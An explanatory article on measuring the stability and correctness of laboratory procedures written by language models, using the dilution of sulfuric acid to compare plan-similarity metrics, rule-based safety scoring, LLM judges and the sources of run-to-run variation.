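# How reliably language models plan multi-step laboratory procedures

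## What a laboratory procedure asks of a language model

A laboratory procedure, or protocol, is a set of written instructions for a lab task. It lists the materials and their amounts, the conditions, and the steps. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write these procedures. Scientists have begun to use the models to get advice, turn published methods into code, and run laboratory robots.

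A model given the same request twice may give two different procedures. The differences may be only in the wording, or they may change what ends up in the flask. A *run* is one complete answer by a model to one request. A *plan* is the procedure in that answer, seen as a sequence of steps that a reader can compare with those of another plan. *Reliability* covers how stable the plans are, whether they are correct, and how limited the harm is when one goes wrong.

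### What a procedure contains

Procedures vary widely in length. In *BioPlanner*, O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023) collected 100 biology protocols from the public site Protocols.io, with an average of 12.5 steps each. *Using semantics for representing experimental protocols* mentions a method for finding where proteins bind to DNA that has 90 steps and uses more than 30 reagents and 10 devices. The number of steps also depends on the writer, because, as O'Donoghue and colleagues point out, the same technique can be described correctly in a single line or in several paragraphs.

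Each action in a step comes with materials, amounts and conditions. In *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make this structure explicit. They trained a model to write procedures using 24 actions, such as making a solution, adding a substance, changing the temperature, filtering and distilling, each with slots for its own details. Older planning software could choose which reactions to run and suggest conditions, but a chemist still had to decide the order of addition, the durations, the temperature changes, and how to isolate and purify the product.

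Human authors often leave such details out. Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho (2018), in *A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences*, examined 530 protocols and drew up a checklist of 17 elements that a protocol should report. One ambiguous instruction they cite is to store samples "at room temperature" until the next stage, with no temperature in degrees and no length of time. They also compared nine journals' instructions to authors and found that only one required authors to point out *critical steps*, meaning steps whose omission, reordering or alteration spoils the result or creates a danger. Language models learn from published text, including procedures with these gaps.

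Order matters in some parts of a procedure and not in others. *OSPAR*, a collection of synthesis procedures with labels for the role of each substance, records whether A is added to B or B to A, because a chemist usually needs to know this to reproduce a reaction. The checklist by Giraldo and colleagues allows for steps that are optional, have alternatives, or can run in parallel.

### An example: diluting sulfuric acid

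Diluting concentrated sulfuric acid from 18 M to make 1 litre at 1 M is a routine task that shows all of these features on a small scale. M (molarity) is the number of moles of a substance per litre of solution, and a mole is the chemist's standard count of molecules. The dilution takes six steps.

| Step | Action | What has to come before it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Put on protective equipment | Nothing |
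| W | Measure out most of the water, about 700 mL | Nothing |
| A | Add 55.6 mL of acid to the water, slowly and with stirring | P and W |
| C | Let the mixture cool | A |
| F | Fill with water to the 1-litre mark | C |
| L | Label the container | Nothing |

The 55.6 mL comes from the dilution equation, which the University of Central Florida's *Stoichiometry of Chemical Reactions* derives from the fact that adding water does not change the number of moles of acid. Concentration times volume is therefore the same before and after:

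C₁V₁ = C₂V₂

18 M × V₁ = 1 M × 1000 mL

V₁ = 1000 ÷ 18 ≈ 55.6 mL

A laboratory reference table, *Appendix 3. Acids and guidelines for their dilution*, gives the same figure for a solution of approximately 1.0 M.

V₂ in the equation is the volume of the finished solution, not of the water added. Adding 55.6 mL of acid to a full litre of water makes more than a litre of solution, at roughly 0.95 M. This is why steps W and F are separate.

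A step's *tolerance* is how much it can vary without affecting the result or the safety of the procedure. Step W has a wide tolerance. *Appendix 3. Acids and guidelines for their dilution* starts with about 700 mL of water, whereas Flinn Scientific, a supplier of teaching laboratories, recommends about two-thirds of the total, or 667 mL. Both amounts work because step F makes up the difference. The tolerance for the acid volume is much narrower because that volume alone determines the final concentration. Two correct plans can still give different acid volumes, because concentrated sulfuric acid varies in strength. An exercise in the Florida chapter puts it at 18.5 M, and a plan that starts from that value should call for 54.1 mL.

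The water has to be in the vessel before the acid, since Washington State University's *Standard Operating Procedure* (2024) warns that the reverse can make the solution boil and splash. The solution has to cool before someone fills the flask to the mark, because warm liquid shrinks as it cools and would end up below the mark. Protective equipment has to be on before anyone handles the acid. The label can go on at any time, even while the container is empty. Six steps can be arranged in 720 orders, 12 of which follow these rules. A comparison that accepted only one of those 12 (protective equipment, water, acid, cooling, filling, label) would reject 11 sound plans.

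### How a model writes a plan

A language model writes a procedure one token at a time rather than looking up a stored procedure and copying it. A token is a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, based on the request and the text written so far. The software around the model picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation with the longer text. This continues until the software picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

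Choosing each token usually involves some chance, and small numerical differences in the computation can also change the choice. Any change then affects what the model writes next. If the first line of a dilution plan calls for 500 mL of water, the later steps build on that volume. If it assumes an 18.5 M stock, the model will probably calculate the acid volume from that concentration. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some can call a calculator. This helps with arithmetic, but the model also writes its reasoning token by token, so the reasoning can differ between runs.

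A language model writes a plan one token at a time, and the protocols in *BioPlanner* average 641 tokens. If a model had a 99.9 percent chance of picking the same token as in an earlier run, given that the two texts had matched so far, the chance that all 641 tokens matched would be 0.999 to the power 641, or about 53 percent. Most mismatches would be harmless, such as "pour" for "add", but a single changed token in an acid volume can matter more than rewording everything around it. Identical wording is therefore a poor test of whether two plans agree.

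### Advising, translating and directing

What an unstable or incorrect plan leads to depends on who or what acts on it.

In the simplest arrangement, a model advises a person. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026) places this at the lowest of five levels of laboratory autonomy, where the system proposes actions and a human selects and carries out each one. That person's knowledge is the safeguard against a faulty plan. An experienced chemist will notice that a plan leaves out the cooling step and may correct it without much thought. A student, who has more reason to ask a model for help, may not notice.

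In translation, the model turns the prose of a published procedure into instructions for a machine. An early system, described by Vaucher, Zipoli and colleagues in *Automated extraction of chemical synthesis actions from experimental procedures* (2020), produced exactly the right actions for 60.8 percent of test sentences. More recent systems often translate into XDL, a formal language for chemical procedures. A separate program called a chemical compiler then combines the XDL script with a description of the equipment to produce commands for that particular robot (*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, 2025).

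A translation can be checked against its source text, but the source is often incomplete or unclear. Kumar and colleagues note that prose for human chemists may only imply the order and rate of additions, or mention the atmosphere several sentences away from the step that needs it. *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation* (Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, 2026) describes a system that extracted 717 procedures from ten publications and classed 427 as ready to execute, 89 as general templates and 201 as lacking information. These counts are rough, because when the researchers checked the classification of 39 procedures by hand, it was right 67.5 percent of the time.

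In a separate test on 150 procedures, the system could correct its own XDL over up to six rounds. By the end, 142 translations had passed a syntax check, a comparison with the original text and a simulation on the intended hardware. Pagel and colleagues caution that passing does not guarantee a complete or accurate procedure. A faithful translation will also reproduce any errors in the original.

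A model that directs a robot also helps decide what happens next while the work is under way. In their review, Kumar and colleagues describe Coscientist, a 2023 system that used the language model GPT-4 to plan experiments, search documentation and write code, which programmable equipment then ran. They consider language models less suitable for directly controlling continuous quantities that affect safety. At higher levels of autonomy, a system chooses and runs experiments within fixed limits, and nobody has to read each plan before the equipment acts on it.

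How much a model may do on its own is separate from how well it plans. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats the model, the software around it, the environment and the person or institution that delegates the work as separate parts of one system. The same dilution plan could go to a chemist who reads it, to a robot programmed not to pour acid into an empty vessel, or to a robot with no such rule. If the plan mistakenly put the acid in before the water, only the robot without the rule would turn that mistake directly into an accident.

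### Precision, bias and correctness

Measurement scientists have long dealt with repeated attempts that give different results, and their vocabulary applies fairly well here. The ISO standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* distinguishes precision from trueness. Precision is how closely results agree with one another under stated conditions. Trueness is how closely the average of many results agrees with the true or accepted value. A lack of trueness is usually called *bias*, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines as an estimate of systematic error. Systematic error shifts results in the same direction each time instead of scattering them.

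Suppose that three models each write the dilution plan five times. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Acid volume in five runs (mL) | Average (mL) | Resulting solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 55.6, 55.6, 55.6, 55.6, 55.6 | 55.6 | 1.0 M every time |
| Model 2 | 52, 59, 55, 57, 55 | 55.6 | From 0.94 M to 1.06 M |
| Model 3 | 27.8, 27.8, 27.8, 27.8, 27.8 | 27.8 | 0.5 M every time |

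Model 2's answers are correct on average but imprecise, and the average is of little use to a chemist, who prepares one flask from one plan. Model 3 is perfectly precise, but its answer is half the correct value, so asking it again would only make a user more confident in the mistake. A plausible cause is confusion between molarity and normality, an older unit that counts both of the hydrogen ions a sulfuric acid molecule can release. In that unit, 18 M acid is 36 N, and dividing 1000 by 36 gives 27.8.

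For language models, *repeatability* is the stability of plans when the request and settings are identical. This follows metrology, where JCGM defines a repeatability condition as one with the same procedure, operators, equipment and location over a short period. *Input robustness* is stability when someone rewords the request, or writes H₂SO₄ in place of "sulfuric acid", without changing the meaning. *Plan stability* covers both. *Correctness*, a separate property, is whether the plan would achieve its purpose if someone carried it out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly distinguishes consistency under identical conditions from robustness under changed ones. It adds two dimensions, whether a system can detect when it is likely to fail and how severe the consequences are when it does, and finds that more capable systems are not automatically more reliable.

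The comparison with measurement only partly applies to plans, because ISO restricts its standard to methods that give a single value on a continuous scale. The acid volume is such a value, but the order of the steps is not. A plan that starts with water cannot be averaged with one that starts with acid, so plans need other measures of agreement.

The distinction matters in practice because most people ask once, and no one can estimate a spread from a single result. Zhu and Cai make the same point about automated systems, where one completed run shows that a task is feasible but reveals little about rare failures. If a model gets the acid volume wrong in one run out of ten, nine users in ten will receive a good plan and may reasonably conclude that the model can do the job, while the tenth will have no other answer to compare the faulty plan with. A laboratory that tried the request ten times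 beforehand would still have about a 35 percent chance of seeing no error.

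## How the stability of a plan is measured

Sound plans can differ in wording, so to measure stability, researchers have to convert each plan into a list of steps with amounts and conditions, then calculate how much the lists differ. Both the conversion and the comparison involve choices that affect the result.

### Turning text into steps

The simplest comparison skips the conversion and counts shared words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, is the share of short word sequences in one text that also occur in another. If the correct instruction is "Add the acid to the water", the dangerous reversal, "Add the water to the acid", contains the same words and four of the same five two-word sequences. "Pour H₂SO₄ into the water" is safe, but only two of its five words and one of its four two-word sequences match. The dangerous sentence therefore gets the higher BLEU score.

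Liu and colleagues consider word-overlap scores insufficient, even though their own model did well on them, because word overlap is insensitive to chemical logic and safety. QFANG, their procedure-writing model, scored 61.3 out of 100 on a version of BLEU that counts runs of up to four words, while GPT-5, given three similar reactions as examples, scored 54.4. One of their examples of the problem is a plan that calls for sodium hydroxide (NaOH) where the reaction needs sodium hydride (NaH), a far stronger base that reacts violently with water. Those formulas differ by one character, whereas "NEt₃" and "triethylamine", two names for the same substance, are 12 single-character edits apart.

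In 2023, O'Donoghue and colleagues avoided differences in wording by comparing code instead of prose. For each protocol, GPT-4 defined a set of *pseudofunctions*, named actions with slots for details such as substance and volume. It then rewrote the protocol as *pseudocode*, a sequence of calls to those functions. An automatic check sent the code back if, for example, a number lacked a unit. A scientist then checked every line and found that 59 of the 100 protocols needed no correction and 17 needed changes to more than three lines.

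The model under test received the title, a short description and the list of permitted functions, and had to write the sequence itself. GPT-3.5 chose functions correctly 93.4 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 91.9 percent of the time. GPT-4 put them in a better order, with about 0.40 edits per reference step against 0.50 for GPT-3.5. When the researchers shuffled the list so that its order gave no hint, the figures rose to 0.72 for GPT-4 and 0.95 for GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows why the order of a plan's actions must be measured separately from the choice of actions.

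Each protocol in that study had its own functions, so *Mix* and *MixSubstance* could count as different actions. Yi, Lim and Yoon (2024), in *ProtoMed-LLM*, observed that this variation made scoring inconsistent, so they gave every model the same short list of biology actions. One of these is *Dilute*, which they define as reducing a solution's concentration by adding solvent. They made it a single action partly because models can make mistakes in the calculations. With that list, most of the acid plan would become one step, and the comparison would no longer include the order in which acid and water are added. Taken literally, the definition even describes pouring water into acid.

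Action lists for chemistry are usually more detailed. Liu and colleagues use 24 actions, extending the set that Vaucher and colleagues introduced in 2020. Each step in QFANG's format also names the mixture it produces, so a program can trace how steps depend on each other. For example, a step might add manganese dioxide to Mixture 1 to produce Mixture 2.

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes these dependencies explicit. The system converts a protocol into a graph whose arrows connect each operation to the ones it depends on, and then into 26 standard actions with standard units. The conversion also makes the level of detail consistent. For instance, an instruction to add dye to every occupied well becomes 17 separate transfers. Without this step, a plan that describes the work in one line would be at least 16 edits away from a plan that describes it in 17.

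Converting text into steps introduces errors. In *ChemActor*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to extract actions from chemical descriptions and tested it on ChemTrans, a collection of 3,950 descriptions paired with action sequences. The best version reproduced the reference sequence exactly in 36.4 percent of cases. Such a converter could therefore turn two wordings of the same plan into two different plans. Running the converter twice on the same text, and once on a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, gives a rough estimate of how much of the measured difference comes from the conversion.

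### Comparing two plans

Researchers in automated planning compared plans long before language models could write them. Some measures define the *distance* between two plans as 1 minus their similarity, where a similarity of 1 means the plans are identical. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) uses this definition.

**Action-set distance.** In classical planning, "plan stability" refers to how much of an old plan survives when circumstances force a change. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared repairing the old plan with planning again from scratch, and found that repair preserved more of it. In one set of their runs, repair changed 8.9 percent of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0 percent, according to Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*. Their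 measure counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans, π and π′:

D(π, π′) = |π ∖ π′| + |π′ ∖ π|

Here π ∖ π′ stands for the actions in π that are missing from π′. If a plan repeats an action, each repetition counts. A distance of zero means the plans contain the same actions, possibly in a different order.

Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, object that this measure treats the plans AB and BA as identical. Their alternative finds the longest series of steps that both plans contain in the same order, then divides the number of leftover steps by the total number of steps in both plans. This gives AB and BA a distance of 0.5. They also add a term for the difference between the final states the plans should reach.

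The extra term does not distinguish adding acid first from adding water first, because on paper both end with a labelled litre of 1 M solution. The danger arises before that point. Leaving out the label does change the final state. If six facts describe that state and the two terms count equally, the dangerous acid-first plan scores closer to the correct plan (0.92) than the plan without a label does (0.87).

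**Jensen–Shannon divergence.** This measure compares how often each type of action occurs. If p and q are the shares of each action in two plans, and m is the average of p and q, then

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

with the sums running over all action types. The result is 0 when the shares are the same and 1 when the plans have no action in common. It suits long procedures that repeat actions, where eight washes instead of ten should count as a small difference. Like the action-set distance, it does not respond to order.

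**Normalised edit distance.** The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives a figure between 0 and 1:

d(a, b) = Lev(a, b) ÷ max(|a|, |b|)

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses this form for agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. O'Donoghue and colleagues divide by the length of the reference instead, so a very long plan can score above 1. *ProtoAct* (2026), on turning biology protocols into robot actions, also measures order with a normalised edit distance.

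Some chemistry papers report only the share of outputs above a similarity threshold, and that share depends heavily on the threshold chosen. In one of ChemActor's tests, 99.2 percent of outputs were at least 50 percent similar to the reference, 69.4 percent were at least 90 percent similar, and 40.1 percent matched it completely. A chemist who read only the first figure could not tell that about 60 percent of the outputs differed from the reference.

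**Kendall's tau.** This measure looks at every pair of steps and asks whether both plans put the pair in the same order. With n shared steps, C pairs in the same order and D pairs in the opposite order,

τ = (C − D) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 when two plans put their steps in the same order and −1 when one plan reverses the other. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) uses a tau-based score as one of its measures for biology protocols. Tau covers only the steps that both plans contain, so it has to be used with a measure that counts omitted steps.

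### Comparing amounts and conditions

For a quantity such as the acid volume, the usual measure is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the average:

CV = σ ÷ μ

The five acid volumes from the invented Model 2 in the previous section average 55.6 mL with a standard deviation of 2.6 mL, so their coefficient of variation (CV) is 4.7 percent. Model 3, which made the same mistake every time, has a CV of zero.

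Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the coefficient of variation (CV), which makes the spread in volumes of a few microlitres comparable with that in volumes of several litres. The CV doesn't work for temperatures in degrees Celsius, because zero on that scale is arbitrary. A standard deviation of 2 degrees around an average of 5 °C gives a CV of 40 percent, but the same temperatures in kelvin give 0.7 percent. For temperatures, it is better to report the standard deviation in degrees.

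A larger CV does not always mean a worse plan, because the formula does not account for each step's tolerance. If five runs call for 500, 600, 667, 700 and 800 mL of water at the start, the CV is 17 percent, yet this spread matters less than the 4.7 percent CV in acid volume.

Some agent studies compare all the details of a step at once. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) divides the number of details two runs share by the total number of distinct details across both. If both runs add sulfuric acid slowly, but one specifies 55.6 mL and the other 54.1 mL, they share two details out of four and score 0.5. They would also score 0.5 if the second volume were 556 mL, because the score ignores the size of the difference.

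Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. Across runs, the average similarity was 0.87 for the sequences of actions and 0.69 for the details within them. The models completed 90.2 percent of runs correctly when the sequences were stable, compared with 61.2 percent when they were not. Stability of the details was not significantly linked to success, since searches for "Alice" and "alice" find the same person. This probably does not apply in a laboratory, where the details are often volumes, temperatures and names of reagents.

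### What the measures make of the acid plans

The dilution from the previous section has six steps: protective equipment (P), water (W), acid (A), cooling (C), filling to the mark (F) and labelling (L). The table compares five other plans to the order PWACFL.

| Plan | Difference from PWACFL | Action-set distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Edit distance | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
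| WPACFL | Water before protective equipment; harmless | 0 | 0 | 2/6 | 0.87 |
| LPWACF | Label first; harmless | 0 | 0 | 2/6 | 0.33 |
| PAWCFL | Acid before water; dangerous | 0 | 0 | 2/6 | 0.87 |
| PWACF | No label | 1 | 0.09 | 1/6 | 1.00 |
| WACFL | No protective equipment; dangerous | 1 | 0.09 | 1/6 | 1.00 |

WPACFL and PAWCFL have the same score in every column, although WPACFL is as good as the original plan and PAWCFL can send hot acid out of the flask. Each swaps two neighbouring steps, which counts as two edits because the Levenshtein distance has no operation for a swap. Six steps make 15 pairs, of which 14 keep their order, so tau is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87.

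Tau is also much lower for the harmless plan that starts with the label (0.33) than for the dangerous swap. Edit distance puts a plan without protective equipment closer to the original than a plan in which someone measures the water before putting on gloves. None of the measures in the columns can account for safety, because each gives every step, or every pair of steps, the same weight.

An obvious remedy is to give important steps more weight, and one way to choose the weights is from the structure of the plan. Tewari weights each step by the number of steps someone must recheck if it fails, counting the step itself and every step that depends on it. If protective equipment counts as a requirement for handling acid, the weights are 4 for P and W, 3 for A, 2 for C, and 1 for F and L. The average weight is 1 + R/n, where n is the number of steps and R is the number of pairs in which one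 step depends on the other, directly or through other steps. Here R is 9 and n is 6, so the average is 2.5 steps.

These weights handle omissions fairly well, since leaving out the water now carries a penalty of 4 and leaving out the label a penalty of 1. But they make the measure worse at judging changes of order. If moving a step counts as a deletion plus an insertion, the smallest penalty for undoing the harmless swap is 8, by moving either P or W. Undoing the dangerous swap only requires moving A, for a penalty of 6. P and W are both important steps, but their order relative to each other doesn't matter, and a weight on a single step can't represent that.

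A chemist lists rules about the order of steps that any sound plan must follow, and a program checks each plan against these rules rather than against one reference sequence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* assigns severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 to violations by agents, and counts only the worst violation in each run. The same scale works for the dilution, although the ratings below are illustrative and another chemist might choose different ones.

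| Rule | Severity if a plan breaks it |
|---|---|
| Water goes in before acid | 1.0 |
| Protective equipment goes on before anyone handles acid | 1.0 |
| The container has a label | 0.5 |
| The solution cools after the acid goes in and before filling to the mark | 0.25 |

WPACFL and LPWACF now score 0, as do all 12 sound orders. PAWCFL and the plan without protective equipment score 1.0, and the plan without a label scores 0.5. The scores now match how a chemist would judge the plans. However, someone has to write the rules for each procedure, and a danger that nobody thought of will not affect the score.

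Averaging can hide the dangerous plans again. The same paper computes a safety score as

1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

The score is 0.9 both when one run in ten adds the acid first (1 − 0.1 × 1.0) and when two runs in ten leave out the label (1 − 0.2 × 0.5). Similarly, the paper keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because an average can mask rare catastrophic failures. For laboratory plans, it makes sense to report separately how many runs break a critical rule.

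A graph can also show where two runs diverge. *GraphACM* (2026) merges equivalent states from repeated runs and compares the actions that follow each state. In the dilution, PWACFL and WPACFL start differently but reach the same state after two steps, with equipment on and water in the flask, and their remaining actions are the same. PAWCFL diverges from the original when the equipment is on and the flask is still empty, and a reviewer could check that point directly. The method works on agents that observe the result of each action. To apply it to a written plan, a program would first have to simulate the states.

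No single measure covers all of this. In *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014) tested whether a planner that optimised one measure of change also did well on others, and concluded that the measures are poor substitutes for one another. A reasonable set for laboratory plans is a measure of omissions, a measure of order, the spread of each important amount, and a list of broken rules.

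### Measuring many runs

With more than two runs, the simplest approach is to compare every pair and take the average. Ten runs make 45 pairs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* defines two kinds of *trajectory consistency* this way. For the choice of actions, it is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, and for their order, it is 1 minus the average normalised edit distance. Three runs that gave PWACFL, WPACFL and PAWCFL would score 1 for the choice of actions but 0.67 for order, because each pair is two edits apart.

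The *number of distinct plans* is easier to picture. Suppose that ten runs produce PWACFL five times, WPACFL twice, and LPWACF, PAWCFL and PWACF once each. Those are five distinct plans, three of them valid. Yagubyan also counts distinct sequences, and found averages of 1.6 to 3.3 in ten runs, depending on the model. The count alone doesn't measure quality, since a model could produce all 12 valid orders of the dilution without making a mistake. The number of distinct *valid* plans reflects harmless variety, while the number of distinct invalid plans shows how many different errors a reviewer must look for.

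Other measures drop the comparison of steps and record only whether each run succeeded. In the example, 8 of the 10 plans follow all the rules, so the success rate p is 0.8. *Outcome consistency* expresses how predictable success or failure is:

C_out = (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This variance is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². The value is 0 for a model that succeeds half the time, 0.36 for one that succeeds 80% of the time, and 1 for one that always succeeds or always fails.

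Small samples inflate this figure. A model with a true success rate of one half has an outcome consistency of 0, but its estimated score over five runs will average 0.2, because five results can never split evenly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used five runs per task.

Two further measures concern several attempts together. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If runs are independent,

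pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

| Success rate p | Outcome consistency | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | above 0.999 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | above 0.999 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | above 0.999 | 0.95 |

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k plans succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. Pass@k is the better measure for a chemist who asks for five plans and can recognise a good one, while pass^k is better for a robot that carries out every plan it receives. If each plan independently has a 0.8 chance of success, the chemist will almost always get a usable plan, but the robot will complete all five without a fault only about a third of the time.

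Stability should be estimated separately for each task, because models with the same average success rate can differ in stability. For example, two models could both have an average success rate of 0.5 over two tasks. If one always succeeds at the first task and always fails at the second, its average pass^3 (the chance that three attempts at a task all succeed) is 0.5. If the other succeeds half the time at both, its average pass^3 is 0.125. A laboratory could use the first model safely once it knew which task to avoid.

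### Embeddings and language models as judges

Writing rules and converting plans takes work, so many researchers leave part of the comparison to another model. One option is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with related meanings should have lists that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them serves as the similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

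O'Donoghue and colleagues compared the details of steps using embeddings from SciBERT, a model trained on scientific text. Embeddings handle synonyms better than word counts do, but the researchers warn that embedding-based scores may miss small differences, such as the order of actions or the relation between substances. For example, "Add the acid to the water" and "Add the water to the acid" could well score as highly similar, because they share the same action and substances. In their experiments, the SciBERT score stayed between 81.8 and 82.8 for both models in all settings, while edits per step ranged from 0.40 to 0.95. The two figures measure different things, but the embedding score alone would have shown almost no difference between the plans.

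Another option is to ask a language model to grade the plans. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a reference procedure, a generated one and a marking scheme with 40 points for the reaction, 30 for isolating and purifying the product, 20 for conditions and 10 for safety and modern practice. They then checked the judge with procedures that they had altered on purpose:

| Change to the reference procedure | Average score out of 100 |
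|---|---|
| Harmless changes, such as "MeOH" for methanol | 90.5 |
| A key reagent replaced with a nonsensical one | 39.1 |
| Two critical steps swapped | 39.7 |
| Wrong reagent and swapped steps | 26.8 |

This is good evidence that the judge detects serious errors, which word overlap often misses. QFANG's best version scored 78.2 and GPT-5 with three examples scored 67.8, so the judge did not simply give higher scores to procedures from its own model. However, the test leaves a gap for the acid plans, because the harmless changes only altered names and the swaps all involved critical steps. A judge that marked down every change of order would have passed, yet it would fail to distinguish WPACFL from PAWCFL. The marking scheme is also a weighted sum with only 10 points for safety, although a hazardous step could lose points under other headings too.

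Earlier judges did less well. O'Donoghue and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between the reference pseudocode and a model's version, and it picked the reference only slightly more often than chance. They could not tell whether the judge was weak or the models' versions were mostly correct. Other researchers they cite had found that a GPT judge preferred longer and more coherent answers, which were not always more accurate.

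Yi and colleagues selected their judge by asking several models to compare a piece of pseudocode with an identical copy. The score should be close to the maximum of 5, and Llama-3 came closest. A model that gave everything a 5 would have done even better, so the test also needs pairs of texts that differ in a way that matters. They also checked whether Llama-3 favoured its own output and found that it did not rate it above GPT-4's.

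Zhang and colleagues use four models as judges, which score a result separately, share their reasons, debate for a fixed number of rounds and then average their scores. The debate may correct one judge's oversight, but the four scores are no longer independent after it. *ProtoAct* uses its GPT-5.3 judge more narrowly, to supplement the automatic measures by checking for validity problems and execution risks that they may miss.

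A judge's scores can also vary between runs, for the same reasons that plans do. If a judge grades ten plans once each, the spread in scores reflects variation in both the plans and the judge's grading. Having the judge grade the same plan ten times shows how much of that spread comes from the judge.

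## Why identical requests produce different procedures

The same request can produce different plans for four main reasons. The software picks tokens partly at random, an early pick affects the steps that follow, the hardware rounds its calculations differently at different times, and providers sometimes change the model behind a product name.

### Random choice of tokens

A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities:

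pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the sampling temperature, and the sum runs over every token in the model's vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Raising the sampling temperature makes it more likely to draw a token other than the top-scoring one.

Suppose a model is about to write the starting volume of water for the acid dilution, and it assigns a score of 2 to 700 mL, 1 to 667 mL and 0 to 500 mL. This example treats each volume as a single token.

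| Sampling temperature | 700 mL | 667 mL | 500 mL | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 77% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 51% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 39% |

The last column gives the probability that two runs pick the same volume, which is the sum of the squares of the three probabilities. Even at a sampling temperature of 0.5, nearly one pair of runs in four disagrees. This disagreement is harmless here because the starting volume has a wide tolerance, but the software samples the acid volume the same way.

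Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens. *Nucleus sampling* keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. At a sampling temperature of 1, the first two volumes have a combined probability of 91 percent, so a threshold of 0.9 would exclude 500 mL.

At a sampling temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the top-scoring token each time, which is called *greedy decoding*. In ordinary prose, this makes the text more repetitive and predictable. *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, from ICLR Blogposts, reports a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of 12.38 for human writing and 13.13 for nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95. Greedy decoding scored only about 1.5 and repeated itself much more. These figures concern natural-sounding text, however, and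 in a laboratory procedure it is not useful for a quantity such as an acid volume to be unpredictable.

Users cannot always choose the sampling temperature. Of the six models that *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) tested on data analysis, GPT-5-mini accepted no custom temperature, and GPT-5.2 accepted one only with its built-in reasoning switched off.

### Early choices and the steps that depend on them

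Some differences between runs affect only one step. If one run starts with 667 mL of water and another with 700 mL, the remaining steps can be the same. But if the runs assume different acid strengths, the acid volume will differ, and so will every later amount that depends on it.

Cui and Alexander observed this effect on a longer task, although not a laboratory one. They gave the models 12 yearly files of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to write code that merged the files, identified reappointments, calculated a rate for each department and year, fitted a regression line and drew a chart. Cui and Alexander tested six models with two ways of prompting and four sampling temperatures, and ran each of the 48 configurations ten times.

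The instructions, like those a manager might give a junior analyst, left some decisions open, such as how to sort the records and handle missing values. The models' choices varied from run to run, mostly in the early stages. The regression results fell into clusters, which suggests that the runs followed a few distinct procedures. Most runs matched a human analyst's finding of no statistically significant relationship. But the estimated slopes differed in size and even in direction, and a few runs would have led a reader to the opposite conclusion. Some of these differences occurred at a sampling temperature of zero.

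A request to "dilute sulfuric acid to 1 M" leaves out details such as the concentration of the stock. If the model assumes 18 M in half the runs and 18.5 M in the other half, the acid volumes for a litre will cluster at 55.6 and 54.1 mL. The average, 54.8 mL, would be slightly wrong for both stocks. In such a case, finding the assumption that separates the clusters and specifying it in the request is more useful than calculating a standard deviation.

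#### How small differences add up

Small differences also accumulate over a long plan. Suppose that a plan has 20 steps, and that each step independently has a 0.98 chance of matching the same step in an earlier run. The chance that the whole plan matches is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

or 67 percent. For a procedure with 90 steps, like the DNA-binding method mentioned earlier, it falls to 16 percent. To reach 95 percent over 20 steps, each step would have to match about 99.7 percent of the time.

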